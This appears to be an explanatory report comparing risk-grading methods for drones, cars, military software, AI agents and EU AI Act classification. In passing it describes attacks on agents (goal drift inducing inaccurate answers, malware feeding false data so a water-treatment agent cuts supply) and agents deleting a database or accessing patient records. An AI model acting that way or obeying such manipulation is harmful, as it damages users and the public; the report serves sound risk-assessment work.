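A 1-meter drone with a top speed of 25 meters a second is in class 3 over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometer, and in class 5 over a suburb with fewer than 5,000. A 3-meter drone with a top speed of 35 meters a second is in class 6 over the same suburb.

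Each tenfold rise in the density of people adds one class, so the scale is logarithmic. For the same drone, class 6 means about a thousand times as many people below as class 3.

A simplified calculation shows why the scale works this way:

> deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × people per square meter × area the crash endangers

Suppose a crash kills everyone within an area of 10 square meters. In the suburb, with 5,000 people per square kilometer, that area contains 0.05 people on average, so the drone can crash at most once in 50,000 hours to meet the target of one death per million hours. At 50 people per square kilometer, it can crash once in 500 hours. The suburb is two classes higher, and the drone has to be a hundred times as reliable there.

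JARUS deliberately requires strict inputs. An operator must use the most crowded part of the area at risk and the highest speed the designer allows, even if the pilot plans to fly slowly. A 1-meter drone that can reach 30 meters a second therefore belongs in the 3-meter column. The one exception is for drones that weigh no more than 250 grams and fly no faster than 25 meters a second, which are in class 1 wherever they fly.

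Because the bands are broad, places in the same band can have very different risks. A crash in a suburb with 4,900 people per square kilometer is almost ten times as likely to hit someone as a crash in a suburb with 510, but both are in the same band.

### Credit for safeguards

An operator can lower the ground risk class with safeguards. A safeguard that cuts the risk by about 90% earns one point, because the scale is logarithmic. The number of points also depends on the safeguard's robustness.

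| Safeguard | Low robustness | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People below are sheltered, for example by buildings | −1 | −2 | Not available |
| The operator restricts where or when the drone flies | No credit | −1 | −2 |
| The crew watches the ground and avoids people | −1 | Not available | Not available |
| The drone hits the ground less dangerously, for example under a parachute | No credit | −1 | −2 |

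A safeguard's robustness is the lower of its ratings for integrity (how well it reduces risk) and assurance (how good the proof is). Assurance is generally low if the operator only declares that the safeguard works, medium if there is supporting evidence such as test results, and high if a competent outside body has verified it. An excellent parachute backed only by the operator's word therefore has low robustness and earns no credit.

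Under this rule, an unproven safeguard counts as weak, however good it is. This is probably the most useful idea in the method for anyone assessing AI, because developers often describe safeguards that outsiders can't check.

### Air risk and the final level

The second rating measures the chance of meeting an aircraft with people on board. Air risk class a covers airspace where such aircraft hardly ever fly, and classes b, c and d cover increasingly busy airspace. An operator can lower the class by avoiding busy times or places. Keeping the drone in the pilot's sight also lowers it by one class, but never to class a. Drones that fly out of sight in classes b to d need a way to detect and avoid other aircraft.

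The two ratings together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. JARUS presents this as a grid, which is equivalent to finding the level for each rating and taking the higher one.

| SAIL | Final ground risk class | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or less | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | None |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | None |
| VI | 7 | d |

If the final ground risk class is above 7, the method does not cover the operation, which normally needs the kind of certification that larger aircraft have.

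The 3-meter drone over the suburb starts in ground risk class 6. Its class drops by one because it would not break through the roof of a house, and by one more because its parachute has good test results, so its final ground risk class is 4. If its air risk class is b, its SAIL is III. Without proof that the parachute works, the ground risk class would be 5 and the SAIL would be IV. Without either reduction, the SAIL would be V.

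The SAIL determines how strictly the operator has to meet 17 safety objectives, which cover design, maintenance, crew training, procedures and weather. At SAIL III, the operator needs only low-robustness evidence that the designer considered safety and reliability. At SAIL V, that evidence must be highly robust, and the parts that matter for safety must also meet an airworthiness design standard with medium robustness, which SAIL III doesn't require. Two points of ground-risk credit therefore save the operator a lot of work, which is a good reason to require proof that the credit is earned.

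JARUS also requires the operator to assess the surrounding area in case the drone flies away. This area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometers and a maximum of 35. At SAIL III, a 3-meter drone of this kind needs only basic containment measures if the surrounding area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometer and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometer.

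The same drone in the same place can score differently under different editions of the method. Del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov (2025), in *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, compared this edition with the previous one, which used kinetic energy instead of maximum speed. For a small drone over a city park in Madrid, the intrinsic class rose from 4 to 6. For a drone under 250 grams, it fell from 4 to 1.

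Del Estal Herrero and colleagues also argue that the population maps are too coarse for drones that fly very low, such as those that inspect buildings or spray crops. For flights below about 150 meters, JARUS suggests map squares at least 200 meters wide, which could average a busy street with the empty field beside it. All three authors worked for drone companies, which would benefit from lighter rules, but their complaint about the maps is reasonable.

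### What the classes leave out

| Feature of the deployment | ISO 26262 | MIL-STD-882E, for software | SORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Severity of injuries | Severity of injuries, damage and cost | Size and maximum speed |
| Mobility | Driving situations | Not rated separately | People below and aircraft nearby |
| Real-time operation | Controllability | Whether anything has time to step in | Not rated separately |
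| Deployment scale | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Traceability and maintainability | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated, but the objectives cover maintenance |

SORA has the narrowest definition of harm, counting only the deaths of third parties, on the ground or in other aircraft. It leaves out injuries that people survive, harm to people involved in the flight, privacy, financial loss, and damage to the environment or critical infrastructure. A drone that films people in their gardens gets the same class as the same drone without a camera. JARUS accepts that authorities may want to consider these harms separately. An advantage of the narrow focus is that deaths are easy to count and authorities rarely miss one.

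None of the three classes rises with the number of copies. SORA's target is a rate per flight hour, so a company with 1,000 drones gets the same class as a company with one. If each drone flies for 1,000 hours a year, the fleet flies a million hours and could kill about one person a year while just meeting the target.

MIL-STD-882E accounts for fleet size better for hardware than for software. Its "remote" probability level for hardware describes an accident that is unlikely in the life of one item but can reasonably be expected somewhere in the fleet. The software table doesn't distinguish between one item and a fleet.

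Correlated failure gets even less attention. JARUS recommends that operators who fly several drones together, as in a light show, check for faults that could affect all of them and work with the authorities to adapt the method, but it gives no formula for doing so.

### Why learned behavior is hard to classify

Engineers can assign a class to a system that uses machine learning, but they have trouble producing the evidence that the class requires. In conventional software, they can trace a requirement such as "stop if the door is open" to particular lines of code. A neural network that recognizes pedestrians has no such lines, because its behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers learned from examples. If engineers performed the code analysis that index 1 requires on a military system containing a neural network, they would examine the program that runs the network but learn little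 about what the network will do.

Testing a learned controller is also slow. Suppose it may cause no more than one crash in 50,000 flight hours, as in the suburban example. To show this with 95% confidence through test flights alone, the operator would need about 150,000 hours without a crash, or 17 years of continuous flight by one drone. A fleet of 100 could do it in about two months, but retraining the controller would change its behavior and weaken the evidence from those flights. The results also apply only to conditions like those in the test.

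JARUS says its method suits all levels of automation. In practice, the method relies mostly on evidence about design, training and procedures instead of huge numbers of flight hours. That works when good engineering practice reliably leads to good behavior, but it does so much less reliably for a learned controller.

ISO 26262 has a different gap because it deals with malfunctioning electronics, and a learned system can make a dangerous mistake when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, the camera and computer can work perfectly while the model mistakes a white truck for the sky. The study for NHTSA excluded such perception failures, though they may be among the most important hazards of a self-driving car.

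The ratings are uncertain for a general-purpose machine such as a household robot, because severity and exposure depend on the task, and engineers can't list every task in advance.

One response is to assume that the learned part will fail. A presentation at NDIA, an American defense-industry association, describes this practice in fault trees, which are diagrams for calculating the chance of an accident from the chances of smaller failures. Analysts typically set the chance of a software failure to 1 if they have no evidence for a lower figure. Suppose a learned model steers a vehicle and an independent brake fails once in 10,000 emergencies. If the analyst assumes that the model always fails, the estimated chance of an accident in an emergency is 1 in 10,000. This approach is safe as long as the independent safeguard can recognize every emergency, which is difficult when the danger is subtle,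 such as a bath that is too hot.

Another response is to look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. In system-theoretic process analysis, engineers ask what would happen if a controller failed to give a command, gave it when it shouldn't, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it going too long or stopped it too soon. The lane-centering study found 48 unsafe commands this way. In one of them, the system detects that the driver isn't paying attention and switches itself off, as designed, which leaves nobody steering.

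The US Army has adopted this analysis for some of its work on AI. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from an Army safety office, Mutuel (2024) warns that existing hazard analysis methods may suit AI poorly and that this method is only part of the solution. The office had begun to revise its criteria for severity, degree of control and the amount of testing. Mutuel also lists AI and harm to civilians among the topics planned for the next edition of the military standard. The current edition already requires programs to assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

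### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) fills part of the gap in ISO 26262. It covers systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies", in which an AI system's output isn't good enough for safety, so the white truck case would be within its scope.

The document describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a car poses no unreasonable risk. For example, to support a claim that its cars detect pedestrians well enough at night, a manufacturer could show that the training data included enough dark streets, that the model passed separate tests in rain and under glare, and that another sensor can trigger the brakes if the camera misses someone. An assessor can challenge each of these points, so they are more informative than a single failure rate that nobody can measure.

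An argument of this kind needs good evidence, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves much of the detail to manufacturers. The document deals mainly with machine learning in general. ISO says it does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, which most self-driving cars use to interpret camera images. It applies only to road vehicles, not to household robots or drones. By February 2026, ISO had already marked it for revision.

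## How do the scoring systems made for AI work?

Most scoring systems made for AI rate several properties of a system, such as how freely it acts and which tools it can use, and combine the ratings into one score or risk tier. Their designers mostly had software agents in mind, so the ratings cover permissions, memory and data in detail but bodies and movement only briefly.

The way a scoring system combines its ratings matters as much as the ratings themselves. Averaging them can hide one severe danger among many mild ones, while using only the worst rating means that a single danger determines the result.

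### An early guide to system properties

In a 2021 guide, Williams and Yampolskiy drew on normal accident theory in an early attempt to judge AI by the properties of its deployment. They started from the view that the harm AI could then do was "limited to power that we put directly in their control". They proposed examining a system before it fails, including how complex and tightly coupled it is and how much harm it could do, and choosing safety measures to match. They also considered the extra risks of greater intelligence.

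One example shows the reason for looking at a system's properties instead of searching for a root cause after each accident. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to use controllers that adjusted themselves to the machine they were running. Some worked normally for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, then settled down again. During the long calm period, the controller had received too little information, so its model of the machine had become inaccurate. The oscillation gave it enough information to correct the model. An investigator would have found no broken part, but the complexity added by the controller was visible from the start.

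The same reasoning applies to potential harm. As Williams and Yampolskiy point out, a machine that kills when it works correctly is much more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions. They wrote before companies commonly gave language models tools and passwords, which the newer scoring systems concentrate on.

### OWASP's AIVSS

The security nonprofit OWASP has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS scores one weakness in one agent from 0 to 10, not the whole deployment.

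An AIVSS score starts from CVSS, the usual scale for flaws in ordinary software, which measures how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how badly that would compromise computer systems. AIVSS then adds points for what the agent could do with the flaw. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that exposes a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent might also read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

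> uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
>
> AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors scores 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | It has no outside tools, or can only read | It has powerful tools, such as cloud accounts or industrial controls |
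| Language | It accepts only structured commands | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely and guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Logs make every action traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It remembers nothing | It keeps memories between sessions |
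| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles as it works |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It takes part in complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | It can't change its own setup | It can change its tools, or write and run code |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default because many attacks on agents are just text that anyone can copy.

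The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. As in SORA, credit depends on proof, so safeguards count as strong only if the organization has validated them and can enforce them consistently.

Suppose a weakness has a CVSS score of 6.0, the agent's factors add up to 7.0, and someone has demonstrated an attack. The uplift is 4.0 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 2.7, which is added to the CVSS score to give an AIVSS score of 8.7. With strong safeguards, the AIVSS score falls to 5.8. OWASP counts scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or higher as critical, so the safeguards lower this weakness from high to medium.

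The mitigated score is below the original 6.0, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score. The factor for strong safeguards is 0.67, which limits the score to 6.7, so a weakness with strong safeguards can never rank as high or critical, whatever damage it could do. An organization that wrongly describes its safeguards as strong can therefore hide a very serious weakness. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their safeguards work.

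A minor flaw in a powerful agent can get a high score. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw's CVSS score is 2.1, but its AIVSS score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that the organization should restrict the agent, for instance by shortening its memory, instead of concentrating on the flaw.

That is sensible advice when a flaw is hard to remove. But the score in such a case mostly describes the agent. The formula would give this example 6.3 even if its CVSS score were zero. The CVSS scores of the ten examples range from low to critical, while their AIVSS scores are all high or critical, so AIVSS gives a security team less help in deciding what to fix first.

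### What AIVSS leaves out

AIVSS covers traceability through its opacity factor, which has little effect on the final score. In the example with a CVSS score of 6.0, going from no traceability to complete traceability lowers the final score from 8.7 to 8.3. If the CVSS score were 9.4, the same improvement would lower the final score by only about 0.06, because 9.4 is already close to the maximum of 10. OWASP gave opacity the full point in all ten of its examples, so the factor doesn't distinguish them.

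No factor measures whether an agent has a physical body, whether it can move around, or how many copies of it exist. An agent that can operate industrial controls gets a full point on the tools factor, but so does an agent that controls a company's cloud account. The multi-agent factor measures coordination, so 10,000 home robots that never communicate would score 0 on it. If a company took a robot arm off the factory floor and put it on wheels, the context factor might rise by half a point because the robot would use more information about its surroundings. That would add about 0.2 to the score in the example with a base of 6.0.

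In one of OWASP's worked examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the supply. The CVSS score is 6.9 (medium), and AIVSS raises it to 9.2 (critical). The final rating seems right, but the increase comes from factors such as the agent's autonomy and opacity, and would be the same if the agent ran a billing system with the same ratings. CVSS has an optional way to account for danger to people, but OWASP's examples use only the base score.

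### TrustX ARC and the worst single score

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) provides a way to rate a whole agent and is intended for organizations that build their own. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The last column gives the scores from the paper's example of physical agents, a group that includes driverless cars and surgical robots.

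| Dimension | Scores 1 if | Scores 3 if | Physical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | Nobody oversees it in real time | 3 |
| Decision scope | Its decisions affect one task | They affect the whole organization | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Its actions are isolated | It runs in continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | It only reads or advises | It has full authority to execute transactions | 3 |
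| System reach | It uses one internal system | It reaches outside systems | 1 |
| Blast radius | A fault affects one user | A fault affects the whole organization or the public | 3 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It has long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | People can fully undo its actions | Its actions are irreversible or cascading | 3 |
| Control authority | It works alone | It directs many agents | 1 |
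| Data sensitivity | Its data are public | Its data are regulated or highly valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | It doesn't combine data | It combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Its outputs are restricted | Data can leave by several tools or outside routes | 1 |

The scores for physical agents add up to 23, an average of 1.92, and the result is high risk.

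An agent is low risk if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is medium risk if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5, and high risk if any score is 3. The assessor rates autonomy separately on a five-level scale, and an agent at the top level is high risk regardless of its other scores.

Apart from that autonomy level, the highest single score determines the tier. The average has no effect, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate low risk from medium. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier. Liu and colleagues also say that the middle autonomy levels can raise a "borderline" agent from low to medium, but it is unclear which agents they could mean.

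The average has no effect, and ranking systems by it would be misleading because a surgical robot would look safer than a program that queries databases. In the same set of examples, software agents that use outside tools average 2.08, which is higher than the average for physical agents. Many of the dimensions concern data, memory or links to other computer systems, and a robot may score low on these.

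Liu and colleagues defend the worst-score rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. One of their examples is software that advises people on decisions. Its average score is only 1.42, but it counts as high risk because it may handle regulated data such as medical records.

The drawback is that the top tier includes most of the agents they scored. Of the seven kinds, four are high risk and none is low. The decision-support software and the surgical robot are in the same tier, for which the recommended controls include outside validation and continuous monitoring. They consider the objection that such strictness could discourage useful tools, citing voice software that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its risks. They reply that early warnings help developers build safeguards.

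ARC gives little credit for existing safeguards. A robot arm behind a good fence would still score 3 for reversibility, because nobody can undo the loss of a finger, and that score alone keeps it in the top tier. SORA, by contrast, lets a drone operator with a proven parachute move to a lower risk class.

Whether an agent makes real-time decisions doesn't affect its tier. The assessor records this in an ARC checklist, but the answer only influences which controls ARC recommends. Two agents with the same twelve scores get the same tier even if one gives people a day to cancel an action and the other gives them nine seconds. Blast radius captures some of the effect of deployment scale, but a public service gets a 3 whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Traceability isn't one of the twelve dimensions, though ARC's recommended controls include audit logs, even for low-risk agents.

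The scoring also leaves a lot to judgment. In another of the paper's examples, Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to make purchases and payments, yet give them a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. That makes them medium risk. Under the rubric's wording, an agent with full authority to execute transactions should score 3, which would make it high risk. With a worst-score rule, one such judgment can change the result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may reach different results.

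### CORTEX and the problem with adding

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of weaknesses, such as data poisoning and discriminatory results. Their system then scores each group for a particular kind of deployment. It first combines likelihood and impact, each rated from 0 to 5, into a basic risk between 0 and 1, then adds five modifiers on the same scale:

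> score = 0.35 × basic risk + 0.15 × context + 0.15 × governance + 0.10 × technical weaknesses + 0.10 × exposure + 0.15 × remaining risk

The context score is higher for sensitive uses, such as services for children, and the governance score is higher for uses that the law regulates more strictly. Technical weaknesses include gaps in traceability. Exposure here means how widely accessible the system is and how sensitive its field is. Remaining risk is the risk left after safeguards such as logging, human oversight and backup systems.

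Oddly, adding these terms gives a positive score even to a weakness with a likelihood of zero. For a public chatbot, the five modifiers alone give such a weakness a score of 0.438, and two of the 29 groups get exactly that score. With the suggested values for a medical diagnosis assistant, an impossible fault would score 0.56, which counts as moderate risk. The formula for expected harm multiplies its terms instead, so the expected harm from an impossible fault is zero.

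The scale is also compressed at the top. Even if the basic risk were 1, the public chatbot's score would be 0.79, below the 0.85 threshold that Muhammad and colleagues set for critical risk. No weakness in such a chatbot can be rated critical unless someone changes the weights or the modifiers.

The modifiers for exposure and remaining risk change the score very little. The suggested range for exposure is 0.6 to 0.9 for general-purpose AI, so moving from a limited deployment to a global one changes the score by at most 0.03. Moving from the best safeguards to the worst in the suggested range for remaining risk adds 0.045.

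The curve that Muhammad and colleagues use to calculate the basic risk also dampens the most serious combinations of likelihood and impact, although they say it amplifies them. Raising likelihood × impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to the basic risk, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. Physical injuries and leaks of personal data both get the maximum impact of 5. Likelihood comes from the number of recorded incidents, with no adjustment for how widely people use the systems.

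The last step simulates uncertainty by varying all the inputs at random, usually 10,000 times. In the published examples, the scores typically vary by only 0.01 to 0.015. This variation is small mainly because Muhammad and colleagues chose narrow ranges for the inputs, so it doesn't show that the scores are precise.

### AURA scores each action

An assessor normally uses ARC before an agent goes into service. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) can also score actions while the agent is working, so it could stop a single destructive command. It calculates a weighted average of an action's risk across several dimensions, such as privacy and human oversight, and scales the result from 0 to 100. In the paper's sample settings, the agent may go ahead if the score is below 30 and must refer the action to a person if it is 60 or more. Scores in between require a safeguard.

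In one example, an agent signs a user up for an unfamiliar website. Submitting the form scores 58, with consent as the largest concern and reversibility also contributing. The agent therefore pauses to confirm which email address to use and to verify the user's identity.

In AURA, unlike ARC, low scores on most dimensions can hide a high score on one. Suppose an action is scored on ten equally weighted dimensions. It gets the maximum risk score for reversibility because nobody can undo it, but only a tenth of the maximum on the other nine. The average is 19 out of 100, so the agent could go ahead. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread, and recommend reviewing any outliers that a low average hides, but their sample thresholds use only the average.

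A language model usually does the scoring, although the paper acknowledges that these models don't judge risk reliably on their own. AURA asks a person when it detects uncertainty, which won't help if the model is confidently wrong. It also stores people's answers, so if a user consistently approves low-risk sign-ups, the agent can stop asking about them. This saves time, but a user who approves requests out of habit could gradually remove the check.

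AURA's main advantage is that an organization can add its own dimensions. A robot maker, for example, could include speed or the number of people nearby, but it would have to choose the scales and weights itself.

### Weighting actions by whether they can be undone

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to insure AI agents. It multiplies the rest of an action's score by how irreversible the action is, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.

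| Action | Irreversibility weight |
|---|---|
| Reading, searching or a trial run | 0.00 |
| Editing a file whose earlier versions are saved | 0.10 |
| Deleting something that can be restored | 0.70 |
| Sending an email or other outside message | 0.80 |
| Making a committed payment | 0.90 |
| Permanent deletion | 1.00 |

The rest of the score depends on how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task the action happens, and how clearly the records would tie a loss to the agent. This last factor, a form of traceability, works in the opposite direction from AIVSS's opacity factor. Clear records raise the score because an insurer is more likely to have to pay a provable claim.

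In one example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions, such as reading files and running tests, score zero, and editing the program scores 0.08. Converting the database scores 0.62 because it overwrites live records without a trial run. The estimated chance of failure rises from about 6% to 23%, so a system with a 15% limit would stop the agent before the conversion.

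In the PocketOS case, for example, a permanent deletion would have a weight of 1.00, and the waiting period that the hosting company added afterward would reduce it to 0.70. That is a modest reduction for a change that lets the owner completely undo the mistake, though Xu and colleagues say organizations should override the default weights when they have good backups.

The zero weight for reading is harder to defend, because reading can be harmful even though it doesn't damage data. After the Medicare breach, one of the main worries was whether the agent had accessed patients' records. Under these weights, an agent that read every record would score zero unless it then sent the records to someone.

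The evidence for the scores is limited. Xu and colleagues tested them on 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents. The scores ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In simulated data, leaving out irreversibility worsened the ranking of risks more than leaving out any other part of the score. But the researchers had generated each simulated action's irreversibility from its underlying chance of failure, so they had partly built in that result.

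The researchers also used estimated losses to decide which of 1,000 coding runs a person should review. Reviewing 19% of the runs cut the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The dollar figures came from their own rules, since there is no history of insurance claims for AI agents to test them against.

Unlike the other systems, the proposal deals explicitly with correlated failure. An insurer can spread the risk of unrelated accidents by selling more policies, but this doesn't work if one faulty model update causes losses for every customer at once. Xu and colleagues therefore treat shared failures as a separate layer of risk, which would need limits on payouts, insurance for the insurer, or government support. Because insurers need comparable records, they also restrict the method to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions, which would exclude a household robot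 that its owner can ask to do almost anything.

### Which features each system scores

The biggest gap is mobility. AURA can include it if someone adds it, and the other four systems don't rate it. An organization whose robot moves among people would need to assess its movement with an engineering method such as SORA or ISO 26262, each of which covers only one kind of machine.

| Feature of the deployment | AIVSS | ARC | CORTEX | AURA | Insurance proposal |
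|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Only as one of several powerful tools | Only through general ratings, such as reversibility | Only as physical injury, under impact | If added | Not scored |
| Mobility | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | If added | Not scored |
| Deployment scale | Not scored | Partly, under blast radius | Partly, under exposure | If added | Partly, with shared failures treated separately |
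| Real-time operation | Not scored | Recorded, but doesn't change the tier | Not scored | If added | Not scored |
| Traceability | Under opacity | Not scored | Under technical weaknesses and remaining risk | Partly, under transparency and accountability | As proof of who caused a loss |
| Maintainability | Not scored | Not scored | Partly, under remaining risk | If added | Not scored |

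## How do governments grade AI deployments by risk?

Governments have no common method of grading AI deployments by risk. The European Union mostly compares a deployment with a list of uses, while Canada's government departments fill in a questionnaire that produces a score. China has a framework with five levels of risk. Singapore lists factors that make an AI agent more dangerous, but doesn't combine them into a grade.

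### A shared vocabulary from the OECD

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a framework in 2022 for describing AI systems in shared terms. It classifies a system's breadth of deployment as a pilot project, narrow (one company or country), broad (one sector) or widespread (across countries and sectors). It also classifies action autonomy into four levels.

| Action autonomy | What happens |
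|---|---|
| None | The system makes a recommendation and a person acts on it |
| Low | The system acts if a person agrees |
| Medium | The system acts unless a person vetoes it |
| High | The system acts without any human involvement |

These levels describe who has the final say, but not how long that person has to use it. An owner's right to veto the deletion of a database is of little use if an agent can delete it in nine seconds.

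The OECD's framework doesn't score autonomy or breadth of deployment, so each government has to decide for itself whether a narrow deployment with high autonomy is riskier than a widespread one with none.

### How the EU decides what is high-risk

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as most live face recognition by police, and sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers of some other systems, such as chatbots, must tell people they are dealing with AI. Most systems have no special rules.

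The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as elevators and medical devices. The AI is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product must also be assessed by an outside body.

The second route is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes ranking job applicants.

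The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the first route. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In an elevator, software that shortens waiting times would probably not count, but software that stops the doors from closing on someone would.

The second route has exceptions too. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts benefit applications by document type might be exempt. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the Dutch tax authority's fraud model would probably have counted as high-risk.

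Developers can decide without permission that an exception applies, but they have to document their reasons and register the system. Of the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems may currently need an outside inspection, so the developer of a hiring program, for example, assesses its own compliance.

According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an assessor must start from the purpose the developer specifies. This is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which has no single purpose. If a customer turns the assistant into a tool for screening job applicants, the customer takes over the developer's legal duties for that tool. The original developer must share documents and known limitations with the customer, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one.

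The European Commission was supposed to provide guidelines with practical examples by February 2, 2026. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19.

### How the EU can add a use to the list

The Commission can add a use to the list if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Article 7 gives eleven criteria for judging the risk, and several match parts of harm potential.

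| Criterion | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| How widely people use the system, or are likely to | Exposure |
| How intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people | Severity and exposure |
| How autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it | The chance of stopping a fault in time |
| How much people depend on the outcome, for example because they can't opt out | Whether people can avoid the harm |
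| How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | How long the harm lasts |

The Commission must also consider harm that has already happened, the vulnerability of the people affected, and the system's benefits.

The criterion about correction is of limited use because almost every candidate will get the same result. *Article 7* never counts harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, and only those harms can put a use on the list.

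The Commission applies the criteria to types of use, not to individual deployments, so a hiring program that screens 50 applicants a year is in the same class as one that screens five million. The Commission also can't use this power to add a new area to the existing eight. If it decided that companion chatbots were high-risk, for instance, it would have to fit them into one of those areas or propose a new law.

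From December 2, 2027, public bodies and certain companies, such as banks that use AI for credit scoring, must assess the effect on people's rights before they start using a listed high-risk system, including how often they will use it and whom it could affect. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until January 15, 2027. The assessment measures exposure better than the system's risk class does, but it doesn't change that class.

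### Machinery, and the new dates

The 2026 amendments moved most of the rules for AI in machinery, such as factory robots, out of the AI Act. Article 6 still determines which of these systems are high-risk, but the requirements will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them by August 2, 2028, and they must protect people as well as the AI Act would. Legislators made the change so that manufacturers wouldn't face two overlapping laws.

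Cars and aircraft already had a similar arrangement. Only a small part of the AI Act therefore applies to many mobile machines, and the Act's high-risk class doesn't distinguish fast machines from slow ones.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, without the new AI requirements |
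| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, originally due in August 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027, and the AI requirements for machinery |

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on how developers manage quality, had been published by then. EUROGIP, a French organization that works on occupational risks, notes that standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available. Until they are, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards, once those exist.

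The amendments also exempt existing designs. If a developer sells one copy of a hiring program before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same program to other customers without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### Legal thresholds based on user numbers

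The AI Act considers the number of users when it grades general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Models with "systemic risk" have extra obligations, including safety tests and incident reports. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take about 290 days to do that many.

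The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the class. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it must consider the model's size, training data, autonomy, tools and number of users, among other things. If at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model, the Act presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the European market. That presumption covers only one of the criteria, so it doesn't automatically mean the model has systemic risk. The number of registered individual users also counts, but has no threshold.

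The number of registered businesses is only a rough measure of how many people are exposed to a model. One airline could offer a model to 50 million passengers, while 10,000 small firms might each have one employee who uses it occasionally. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can also run it without registering with anyone.

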